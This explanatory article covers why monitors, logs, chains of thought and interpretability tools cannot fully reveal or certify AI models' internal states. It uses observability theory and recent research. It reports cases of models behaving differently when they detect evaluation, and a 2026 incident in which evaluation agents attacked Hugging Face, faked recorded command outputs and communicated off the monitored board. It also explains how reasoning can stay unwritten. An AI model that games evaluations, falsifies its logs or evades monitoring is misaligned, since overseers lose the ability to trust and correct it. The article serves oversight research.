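# Internal states of AI systems that monitoring cannot observe or certification cannot express

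## What does it mean for an internal state to be unobserved or inexpressible?

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and computes a continuation piece by piece. Along the way, it produces enormous quantities of intermediate numbers. These matter for safety because two runs of a model can produce the same visible text and still lead to different behaviour later. Some researchers build tools for inspecting these numbers, but an inspection tool picks up only part of what a network computes. Others develop ways of proving or certifying how a network will behave, but a guarantee has to be written in some language, whether English or a formal logic, and that language may be unable to express the fact that matters.

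Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer and each position in the text the network computes an activation, a vector that usually runs to thousands of numbers. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. The Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, credits the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The *Review* of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) gives the update in two steps:

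$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h h(x_i), \qquad x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream as it enters, each $h$ is an attention head (a component that brings in information from other positions in the text), and $m$ is a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Each component adds its output to a shared sum, so a particular contribution, which may be small, has to be separated from the total. *Talking Heads* examined a mechanism in two language models and found that components write features into a few directions of the stream, from which later layers read them. One such subspace, in the older model GPT-2, has three dimensions.

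The internal state of a running AI system is everything in it that can affect its later behaviour. This includes activations, caches of earlier computation, hidden prompts that an operator has placed before the user's text, and memory stored from previous sessions.

People use several tools to inspect or vouch for such systems. An output log records what the system wrote and did. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen property from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a learned dictionary that rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features. It rests on the premise, stated in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, that many activations are close to such sparse sums. Verbalizing tools turn activations into prose. The main example is the natural language autoencoder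 (NLA), presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It pairs a model that describes an activation in text with another that rebuilds the activation from that text. A formal proof shows mathematically that a network satisfies a stated condition for every input in some range.

### Sensors and certifying languages

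Robotics has a vocabulary for unobserved states because a robot must act on sensor readings and cannot access the state of the world directly. *Sensors* (LaValle, 2020) defines a sensor as a set of possible readings together with a map from states to readings. Several of its examples are deliberately limited. The odd/even sensor takes an integer and gives only its parity, the selective sensor gives only the first component of a pair, and the null sensor always reads 0. Grouping the states that produce the same reading divides the state space into non-overlapping sets, and LaValle treats this partition as the sensor's resolution.

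The definition applies directly to neural networks. A sensor is a map $s$ from internal states to readings, where a reading may be a line in a log, a probe's score or a paragraph of description. A difference between two states is unobserved when $s$ gives the same reading for both.

A certifying language is a set of statements, each true of some sensor readings and false of others. A difference between two internal states is inexpressible when the sensor gives them different readings but no statement in the language is true of one reading and false of the other.

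Now take a property $P$ that each state either has or lacks, such as "this state does not lead to failure". The sensor suffices to certify $P$ exactly when, for all states $x$ and $y$,

$$s(x) = s(y) \;\Rightarrow\; P(x) = P(y).$$

If the condition holds, all states that produce the same reading have the same value of $P$, so a table can list the correct verdict for each reading. If it fails, two states produce the same reading but differ in $P$, and any verdict computed from that reading is wrong for one of them. Better statistics or a more skilled analyst can't fix this, because they would still have only the reading to work from.

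Sufficiency therefore always depends on the purpose. *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* (2025) has a version for robots, in which a sensor is sufficient for a policy if a robot that reacts to the readings alone completes its task from any starting point. Such a robot may know very little about where it is. Some pairs of sensors can be ranked regardless of the task. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (Tiwari, Sakcak and colleagues, 2022) explains that when one sensor's partition subdivides another's, the finer sensor can simulate the coarser one, because some function turns its readings into the other's. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) connects this to an older ordering by the statistician David Blackwell, in which one experiment beats another only if it does so for every possible way of scoring decisions. Many pairs cannot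 be ranked this way. A probe on a middle layer and a log of the final text can each detect things the other misses, so asking which is better makes sense only once someone has named the property to be detected.

Real readings are also often noisy. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same internal state can yield different chains of thought. With noise, two states are indistinguishable when they give every reading with the same probability. Even mild interference can make a reading useless. In another of LaValle's examples, an unknown disturbance may add 1 to the integer before the odd/even sensor reads it, so we can't learn anything about the integer from the reading unless we know something about how often that happens.

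### A state of three bits

Suppose the whole internal state is three bits, $(a, b, c)$, and the sensor reads $a$ and $b$.

Suppose the system fails whenever $c = 1$. Because $c$ is unobserved, the states $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ both give the reading $(1,0)$, though the first is safe and the second fails. Each of the four possible readings likewise fits one safe state and one failing state, so no statement about $a$ and $b$, in any language, can certify any state as safe.

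An insufficient sensor can sometimes be more useful than this. If failure required both $c = 1$ and $a = 1$, a reading of $a = 0$ would guarantee safety even with $c$ unobserved, although a reading of $a = 1$ would leave both failure and safety possible.

If the system instead fails when $a$ differs from $b$, the sensor is sufficient, since $c$ no longer matters. But if the certifying language contains only conjunctions of single-bit statements, such as "$a = 0$" or "$a = 1$ and $b = 0$", it cannot express the safety condition "$a = b$", which is true of the readings $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and false of the other two. A conjunction that mentions either bit fixes that bit's value, so it is false of at least one safe reading. The only conjunction true of both safe readings is the empty one, which mentions neither bit and is also true of the unsafe readings.

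So no conjunction is equivalent to "$a = b$", even though the language can distinguish any two readings. The certifier can still write a sound certificate, meaning one that accepts only safe states. Both "$a = 0$ and $b = 0$" and "$a = 1$ and $b = 1$" are sound, but the first rejects the safe reading $(1,1)$ and the second rejects the safe reading $(0,0)$. Issuing both certificates and accepting a state that meets either would work, though that amounts to adding "or" to the language.

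Software verification has long had this problem. Ball, Podelski and Rajamani (2001), in *Boolean and Cartesian Abstraction for Model Checking C Programs*, describe a method that replaces a set of bit vectors with the smallest product of per-bit sets that contains it. Applied to the safe set $\{(0,0), (1,1)\}$, this gives all four combinations, so an analysis using the method could raise a false alarm about a program whose two bits always agree. Ball et al. accepted this loss of precision to reduce computation. According to *Software Model Checking via Large-Block Encoding* (2009), finding the strongest conjunction takes one query to an automated solver per basic statement, while finding the strongest combination with "and", "or" and "not" requires going through the satisfying assignments, of which $n$ basic statements can have as many as $2^n$.

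The remedies also differ. An unobserved difference requires another sensor, which a richer language cannot replace, whereas an inexpressible difference requires another term in the language. In the example program that Ball and his co-authors analyse, "$x$ equals $y$" is one of the basic statements, so the relation can be expressed directly. Their verification project, SLAM, repeatedly looked for new basic statements whenever the existing ones could not settle the question.

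Database theory has an example of both failures. *Datalog Rewritings of Regular Path Queries using Views* (Francis, Segoufin and Sirangelo, 2015) defines a view of a database as determining a query when databases with the same view always give the same answer, which is the sufficiency condition. Suppose a view of a network of nodes and arrows lists which pairs of nodes are connected by a path of length 3 and which by a path of length 4. The view does not determine which pairs are connected by a path of length 2, because a lone node and a two-step path both give an empty view. It does determine which pairs are connected by a path of length 5, but no formula in the common language of conjunctive queries can compute that answer from the view. This is because adding entries to the view can remove an answer, while in that language it can only add answers. First-order logic, which has "for all",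 does contain a suitable formula.

The language is more limited when its readers are human. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) models the user of an interpretable system as someone with a fixed vocabulary and a limited capacity for combining its terms. One requirement is that fixing the values of the user's concepts should fix the model's output, which is the sufficiency condition again, with concepts as the readings. Another is that the rules stay short enough to follow, since a rule with a thousand conditions may be well defined but useless to a person. The vocabulary may also lack a term, as when a network relies on a concept that people have never named, or when nobody can write "harmful" as a formal specification.

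### Outside access and access to the weights

How much of an AI system's internal state goes unobserved depends heavily on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor can send queries and see outputs, from white-box access to the weights (the fixed numbers that training produced), activations and gradients, and adds a category for documents and training information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the least an auditor should have, because it yields evidence about the particular system under audit, and notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data.

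An outside auditor observes a system through its behaviour in the tests they ran. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that if a model can pick up cues that it is being tested, the results identify only a class of possible models that all comply under test conditions. The auditor cannot tell from the results which of these models they have. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently without them. This shows that such models can exist but does not estimate how common they are. Whether better questioning could recover more of the internal state from outputs is a separate problem.

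Someone who holds the weights can observe much more, because the network is a deterministic function of its input and they can recompute and record every activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this situation is odd by the standards of other sciences. Researchers can measure exactly, repeat experiments perfectly and intervene anywhere in the network, yet they still struggle to understand it. No activation is hidden in principle, but cost, gaps in logging and the difficulty of interpreting activations remain obstacles.

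The storage needed to record a model's internal states is easy to underestimate. For a model with 60 layers and a residual stream of 5,000 two-byte numbers, recording the stream once per layer takes 600 kilobytes per token, compared with roughly four bytes for the token's text. A million tokens take 600 gigabytes. Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk to train its Gemma Scope SAEs on the small open Gemma 2 models. For the successor toolkit, which covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data. Those data were collected for building research tools, and recording all the traffic of a popular commercial model would take far more storage.

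Someone can recompute activations later instead of storing them, but only with the exact input, including the hidden prompt, the retrieved memory and every token the model sampled. If the operator did not log these, no one can reconstruct the activations from a particular conversation using the weights alone.

Interpretation is harder. A complete recording passes the sufficiency test for every property that the state determines, because different states always give different readings. A table matching each reading to the correct verdict therefore exists, but nobody has it, and it would be far too large to write down. Full access turns unobserved differences into inexpressible ones, because the relevant difference is somewhere in the recorded numbers but no one has a statement that picks it out.

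### How much a reconstruction leaves out

SAEs and NLAs shrink the recording to something a person can read, and the usual measure of what survives is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Write $h$ for an activation, $\hat h$ for the tool's reconstruction of it and $\bar h$ for the average activation. Then

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

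The numerator is the mean squared error of the reconstruction, and the denominator is the variance of the activations. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the tool does no better than guessing the average every time. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. The remainder is the part of the activations that the reconstruction leaves out.

A tool can have a high FVE without being sufficient, because FVE depends on the size of the variables it recovers and sufficiency does not. Suppose the three bits are stored as numbers, with $a$ and $b$ each equally likely to be $+10$ or $-10$ and $c$ equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, all independent. The total variance is $100 + 100 + 1 = 201$. A tool that recovers $a$ and $b$ exactly and guesses the average for $c$ has a mean squared error of 1 and an FVE of about 0.995. If failure depends only on $c$,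 that tool is useless for certifying safety, while a tool that recovers $c$ alone is sufficient with an FVE of about 0.005. Real activations may be less extreme, but a high FVE alone cannot rule out such a case.

### When silence counts as evidence

A monitor usually detects nothing, but that does not always mean nothing was there. Tiwari and colleagues describe a robot's compressible touch sensor, which reads 0 both when it hangs free in the air and when its tip rests against a wall without pressing. They add a contact detector at the tip so that the two cases give different readings.

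A sensor's silence is evidence that something is absent to the extent that the sensor would have responded if it were present. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model's state has some dangerous property, and the sensor never raises a false alarm. If the sensor detects the property 90% of the time, silence lowers the chance to about 1.1%. If it detects the property 5% of the time, silence lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. With LaValle's null sensor, the chance stays at 10% however long the sensor runs.

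With AI systems, it is difficult to find out the catch rate, which is how often a monitor detects a state that is present. During Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found transcripts in which the model's text showed no suspicion of a test, while NLA descriptions of its activations indicated that it did suspect one. If those descriptions are right, the lack of suspicion in the text was weak evidence that the model believed the situation was real. But NLAs also produce false statements, and the researchers concede that they had no ground truth to check against, because the model's beliefs are unobservable. They therefore tested the NLA indirectly, and found that its descriptions mentioned evaluation more often on test transcripts than on real user traffic, and less often once they had rewritten the tests to look more realistic. This is decent evidence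 that the NLA responds to something connected with suspicion of a test, but it doesn't establish a catch rate. Without one, nobody can say how much to conclude when NLA descriptions don't mention suspicion either.

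## Can a system's internal state be recovered from its outputs?

Control engineers face a version of this question when running an aircraft or a chemical plant requires knowing quantities that no instrument measures. They have to infer those quantities from the readings they do have. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out when this is possible for linear systems. A system is observable if its readings over time determine the internal state it started in. A single reading may fit many states, but a sequence of readings can distinguish between them because hidden quantities often influence later readings.

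### Kalman's test

In the simplest case the state is a vector $x_t$ of $n$ numbers, a matrix $A$ updates it at each step, and a matrix $C$ gives the reading:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t.$$

The observer knows $A$ and $C$ but sees only the readings. The first reading is $Cx_0$, the second is $CAx_0$, and so on, which gives a set of equations for the unknown $x_0$. Stacking their coefficients produces the observability matrix:

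$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank $n$, meaning that its rows give $n$ independent equations for the $n$ unknowns. More readings don't help, because $A^n$ and all higher powers are linear combinations of the lower ones.

Take a state with two coordinates and the sensor $C = [1 \;\; 0]$, which reads only the first. Suppose that

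$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The rank is 1. The first coordinate stays constant, while the second halves at each step and never affects the first. A system that starts at $(3, 8)$ and one that starts at $(3, -100)$ both give a reading of 3 at every step.

Now keep the same sensor and change the dynamics:

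$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

At each step, the second coordinate is added to the first, as velocity is added to position. The observability matrix has rank 2. Starting from $(3, 8)$, the readings are 3 and then 11. Subtracting the first reading from the second gives 8, the second coordinate, which no sensor measured.

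*When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) gives an equivalent test using eigenvectors, the directions that $A$ only stretches or shrinks. The system is observable when $C$ gives a nonzero reading for every eigenvector. In the first system, $(0,1)$ is an eigenvector and the sensor reads it as 0. In the second, every eigenvector lies along $(1,0)$, and the sensor gives a nonzero reading for it.

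A system can pass this test even if its state is hard to recover in practice. Suppose the second coordinate adds only a thousandth of its value to the first at each step. The rank is still 2, but to estimate the second coordinate, the observer must multiply the difference between two readings by 1,000, so a measurement error of 0.01 in that difference becomes an error of 10 in the estimate. Engineers quantify this with the observability Gramian, a matrix whose small eigenvalues correspond to parts of the state that barely affect the output. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies the idea to Mamba, a type of language model that keeps a running internal state separate from its text. The outputs in that analysis are logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token, which carry far more information than the single token a user sees.

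### State that matters only later

An unobservable coordinate can still be harmful. In the first system above, a second sensor $[0 \;\; 1]$ would read the hidden coordinate immediately. That coordinate matters if another part of the machine depends on it, even though the original sensor never detects it. For an AI agent, the two outputs might be its chat replies and the commands it runs.

Later inputs can bring out a hidden coordinate too. In a linear system a known input adds a known amount to each reading, which the observer can subtract, so a clever choice of inputs reveals nothing new. Many other systems are different. Suppose the input $u_t$ controls how strongly the second coordinate, $b_t$, affects the first, $a_t$:

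$$a_{t+1} = a_t + u_t b_t.$$

As long as the input is 0, the readings of $a$ stay constant whatever $b$ is. After the first input of 1, the next reading reveals $b$. Language models are closer to this case. A shop's assistant with a hidden instruction to refuse refunds on certain items may answer questions about delivery times exactly as it would without the instruction. The difference may appear only when a customer asks for a refund on one of those items.

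How long hidden state matters depends on how the system changes over time. A hidden coordinate that halves at every step loses more than 99.9% of its size in ten steps, so an observer who guesses 0 will soon be nearly right. Engineers call a system detectable if its hidden state fades this way, which a stored instruction does not.

### Language models as dynamical systems

In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024), Liu, Soatto and colleagues asked whether language models are observable in Kalman's sense. They later published a revised version as *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025). They half-jokingly used "feelings" to mean internal trajectories that the text doesn't reveal, and they don't suggest that the models are sentient.

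One model of text generation treats the context window, the last $c$ tokens of text, as the state. At each step the network $\phi$ turns the window into a vector, and a rule $\pi$ turns that vector into the next token. The window then drops its oldest token and adds the new one.

Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues concerns models that work only with text. After $t$ visible tokens, an observer can reconstruct the last $t$ tokens of the model's window, and after $c$ tokens, where $c$ is the window's length, the whole of it. This is because every token the model emits enters the window, so after $c$ tokens the window contains nothing else. For example, if a model with a three-token window starts from an unknown prompt and writes "the cat sat", its state is now exactly "the cat sat". The observer may never learn the prompt, but the prompt can now affect later output only through the visible text.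 Anyone with the weights can then recompute the activations. Liu and colleagues state the theorem for deterministic models, but the argument would also hold under random sampling, since it requires only that the chosen tokens are visible.

That last condition often fails in practice. Context windows can now hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, so most conversations end long before visible output fills one. Many products keep some text permanently at the front of the window. Some also hide the model's written reasoning, which takes up space in the window too.

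According to Theorem 2 (Theorem 3 in the 2025 version), some models that feed continuous vectors back into themselves instead of tokens are neither observable nor reconstructible. Kalman's first example shows how this could happen. If the vector has two coordinates and the displayed word depends only on the first, the second can keep changing without ever affecting the text. But the theorem as worded uses a single map both to feed vectors back and to produce output, whereas the proof in the preprint requires two different maps. With a single map, an observer would see the fed-back vectors and could fill in the window just as in Theorem 1. Even if the theorem is read as allowing two maps, it establishes only that unobservable systems of this kind exist and leaves open whether training would ever produce one.

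### Hidden prompts and hidden memories

The experiments concern a simpler gap. Liu and colleagues added a slot at the front of the window that the user can't see, and filled it in four ways:

- In Type 1 the slot holds one ordinary token, which never changes.
- In Type 2 it holds a fixed vector that need not match any token. The researchers made these vectors by averaging ten random tokens.
- In Type 3 it works as a short memory. After each step it stores a weighted blend of the model's $m$ highest-scoring candidates for the next token.
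- Type 4 averages each new blend with what the slot already held, so traces of the whole conversation remain.

For the first two types, the observer had to work out what was in the slot. For the two memories, the observer knew the starting content and had to work out $m$, which could be any number from 1 to 20.

The researchers ran GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B on ordinary sentences, always took the highest-scoring next token, and compared up to 100 tokens of the resulting text. The table gives the largest group of hidden trajectories that produced identical text, as a share of all trajectories tested.

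| Hidden content | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| Type 2, fixed vector | 70% | 15% |
| Type 3, one-step memory | 80% | 30% |

The Type 4 memory was not observable either. Different hidden prompts produced different sequences of internal vectors, but these differences did not appear in the text.

A shortage of text can't explain the Type 2 result. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $2.7 \times 10^{40}$ ways to choose ten tokens, and nine tokens of output allow more distinct texts than that. The models had 100 tokens, but in many cases the hidden vector never changed which candidate scored highest. Reply length does become a limit for longer prompts. If a model always picks the highest-scoring token, no single reply of fewer than 1,000 tokens can distinguish all possible hidden prompts of 1,000 tokens, though sensible prompts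 are a tiny fraction of those.

These percentages are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-2 from 2023, and the 2025 version reports the same figures for the same two models. GPT-2 also tends to repeat itself when it always takes the top-scoring token. In one example from the preprint, it wrote "I am not sure if they can" and then repeated it at every memory size from 3 to 19. A hidden prompt in a real product is many sentences long and probably affects the text much more than a single token does.

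Always taking the top token also discards information. If one hidden prompt gives the likeliest word a probability of 60% and another gives it 55%, the output is the same. A user who could instead sample the reply hundreds of times would start to see the difference. Fewer of Liu and colleagues' hidden prompts might count as unobservable if the test is whether whole output distributions match, as in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (2026). However, someone reading the log of one conversation has only one sample.

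Better user prompts make hidden prompts much easier to tell apart. For GPT-2 with a Type 1 prompt, Liu and colleagues searched for the user prompt that would best separate 1,000 possible hidden tokens. The largest indistinguishable group fell to about ten tokens, or 1% of the total. Hand-written prompts did worse, including a direct request to print the first token. But the optimized prompt was a continuous vector, which a user can't type, and finding it required access to the model's internals. The search worked fairly well on Type 2 prompts and poorly on the two memories. It is not known whether a better search could separate every hidden prompt.

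Researchers can calculate how much a text reveals about a hidden state if they plant that state themselves. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) does this with the small open model Gemma-2-2B. While the model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions taken from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token there was a 5% chance of switching to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then computed what an ideal observer would conclude from the text, given the switching rule and the model's exact token probabilities under each direction. This observer identified the current direction 76% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, and no one using the same text up to that point could do better on average.

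The direction usually changes before the observer has seen enough text to identify it reliably. Each token supplied about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence (a nat is a unit of information), and identifying one of eight equally likely directions takes about 2.1. A direction lasted 20 tokens on average, long enough for only 1 or 2 nats. When Jerpelea trained a small transformer on the text alone, without access to the original model, a probe on its activations identified the direction 58% of the time. The 76% ceiling depends on how strongly Jerpelea pushed the model in each direction, and it comes from a single preprint about a planted variable, so it isn't an estimate for hidden prompts in general. Still, the result shows that even a perfect reader may be unable to fully recover a state that influences every word of a text.

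### What agents keep outside the log

A deployed agent often has more hidden state than one slot at the front of its context window. The mildest case is the cache, where a transformer usually stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If the log contains the complete input, the cache adds no new information unless something outside the text influenced those results when they were computed. The cache can then carry that influence forward. Jerpelea rebuilt the cache at every token so that earlier steering couldn't persist there and spoil the ideal observer's calculation.

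Persistent memory makes an agent's internal state harder to recover from its outputs. If an agent resets after every task, its designers can consider each task separately and conclude that the agent is behaving well if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorized. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reasoning fails once an agent keeps state between tasks. In the paper, this state includes memories, task lists, permissions, credentials, workspaces shared with other agents, and triggers that determine when an agent acts unprompted. A summary from months ago may override newer evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher, and a stored preference may silently fill in part of a command. The current session's log could then show the command without showing that part of it came from a stored preference.

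Inspecting an agent's memory afterwards may not show what the agent had available when it acted, because agents revise, condense and delete what they store. A summary can drop the exact date or identifier that a later action needed, and information from a deleted record can survive in other records derived from it. An investigator therefore needs a copy of the memory from the time of the action. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on such agents and found that the field concentrates more on storing and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it, though they describe the sample as a map of the field and not a census. If nobody can recover the state, an investigator could still try to bound how much it could change the agent's behaviour.

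When an agent delegates part of a job to a sub-agent, its own log may contain only the request and the answer, while the work in between is in a separate log, if one was kept. Agents that exchange messages through a shared channel create a similar problem, because the reason for one agent's action may be in another agent's transcript.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 let investigators test how much of a system's internal state they could reconstruct afterwards. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members from METR,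 which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

The investigation drew mainly on a copy of the board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the raw chains of thought. To check how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one, which it found for 93 of them. It could link six more to a likely author, but most of these came from after the author's transcript broke off or from a period erased by a reset of the agent's computing environment. METR estimated that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. One agent affected by a reset wrote in its reasoning about seeing messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. The board had kept a record of that period that was missing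 from both the transcript and the agent's context.

This is a good rate of recovery, but it depended on having two records to compare. On its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the relevant agent activity. Tracing messages from the board revealed that transcripts were missing. METR also found that some agents had communicated outside the copied board. It judged from its scans of the transcripts that this was a small minority of the traffic, but that estimate is less certain because METR had no complete record of the other channels.

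The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When METR hid known times and predicted them from neighbouring ones, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes. The worst prediction, in a stretch with few known times, was off by about nine hours, which could make an effect appear to come before its cause.

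In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had faked the recorded results of some of their own commands. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. Kalman's analysis assumes a fixed sensor that the system cannot tamper with, so when agents can alter their own log, an observer also has to consider whether the readings are genuine.

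There was also far too much text for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the agents but was not confident it would have caught any.

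The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. For those agents, the investigators had to rely on the surviving text and could not rerun them to look for anything computed but not written down.

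## How much reasoning can a model do without writing it down?

The Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on chains of thought, which contain only the reasoning that an agent put into words. A standard transformer can leave out only a limited amount of its reasoning, because information can't move from a later layer back to an earlier one. During a forward pass, the computation that produces one token, information moves up through the layers, and attention brings it in from earlier positions in the text. A result that first appears at layer 40 is therefore available only from layer 41 onwards. To use that result at layer 1, the model has to write a token, which it then processes from the first layer on the next pass.

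Suppose a task applies a scrambling rule to a number 1,000 times in a row, with no shortcut, and a 60-layer model needs two layers for each application. The model can do 30 applications per pass, so it needs 34 passes and must write down the running value 33 times before the answer. A reader sees every thirtieth value. If the task involves only 20 applications, the model can produce the answer in one pass, and the reader sees no intermediate values.

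*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that a central reason to monitor written reasoning is that models have to think out loud on hard tasks, which gives people a chance to notice misbehaviour in the text. The paper's subtitle calls this opportunity "fragile". It was a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Later work tried to measure how much a model can do before it has to write.

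### Counting the steps between two tokens

Counting layers is the obvious approach, but people disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead break the network down into a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. A circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits compute the same function $f$, so they use the shallowest:

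$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over circuits of reasonable size that compute $f$, and $P$ over the paths through $C$. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which would make even a long computation look shallow. An analyst marks the points in the circuit that people can read, such as written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth between such points.

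Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple nonlinear function, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which takes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them (2 steps), which takes 3.

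If a network with a depth of 9 runs three times, with each output fed back in as the next input, the whole run has 27 serial steps. The opaque depth is still 9 if the network writes out each result as a readable token, but it is 27 if the results stay internal.

Work that can be done in parallel adds little to this measure. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 10 steps, because each step adds pairs of numbers at the same time and halves how many remain. A network can therefore do a great deal of arithmetic in one pass, and the limit applies only to work in which each step needs the result of the one before. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems, including a standard form of planning, require long chains of such steps whatever the method.

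Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the opaque depth of Google's open Gemma 3 models is at most 4,490 for the smallest version they analysed, with 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps for the largest model. These figures are upper bounds because nobody can search every possible circuit for the shallowest one. A model may also use much less depth than its architecture allows.

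Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a residual stream of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

With 60 layers, a stream of 5,000 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$ steps. Most of these steps add up long lists of numbers, so they amount to far fewer than 5,160 separate thoughts. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can chain together about five million steps, but it produces a readable token at least once every 5,160 steps.

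Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model that writes out a chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly because developers have lengthened models' reasoning by letting them write more. Agents that exchange text, as those in the Hugging Face incident did, don't add to depth, because people can read the messages.

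All these figures depend on what counts as readable. Sheffield et al. count a point in a model as readable if the model started out imitating human text or similar material there, its outputs there stay within the vocabulary it learned, and nobody has altered the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data. Developers can check this before training begins, but a chain of thought still counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish. Low depth therefore means that long serial reasoning has to pass through tokens, but people may still be unable to understand those tokens.

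### Reasoning that never needed writing

Two models with the same depth can differ greatly in how much reasoning they do per pass. In the scrambling example, a better-trained model of the same depth might need only one layer per application, so it would finish in 17 passes and write 16 intermediate values instead of 33. Some researchers deliberately train models to do in one pass what previously took several written steps, without changing their depth.

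UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, suggest a large increase in how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. The tests measured how long people need for competition maths problems that a model can solve half the time in a single forward pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI warned that Astra's figure might be inflated because the problems, or ones like them, may have been in its training data. Even half the measured gain would mean that models can now do much harder work without leaving a written trace. A tool called the Jacobian lens has revealed unwritten intermediate steps in models' activations.

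It is unclear how much of this gain came from extra depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, because those models may have been shallower than GPT-4. Nobody has established how much harder a problem a deeper model can solve without writing down its reasoning.

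### Written reasoning that omits the cause

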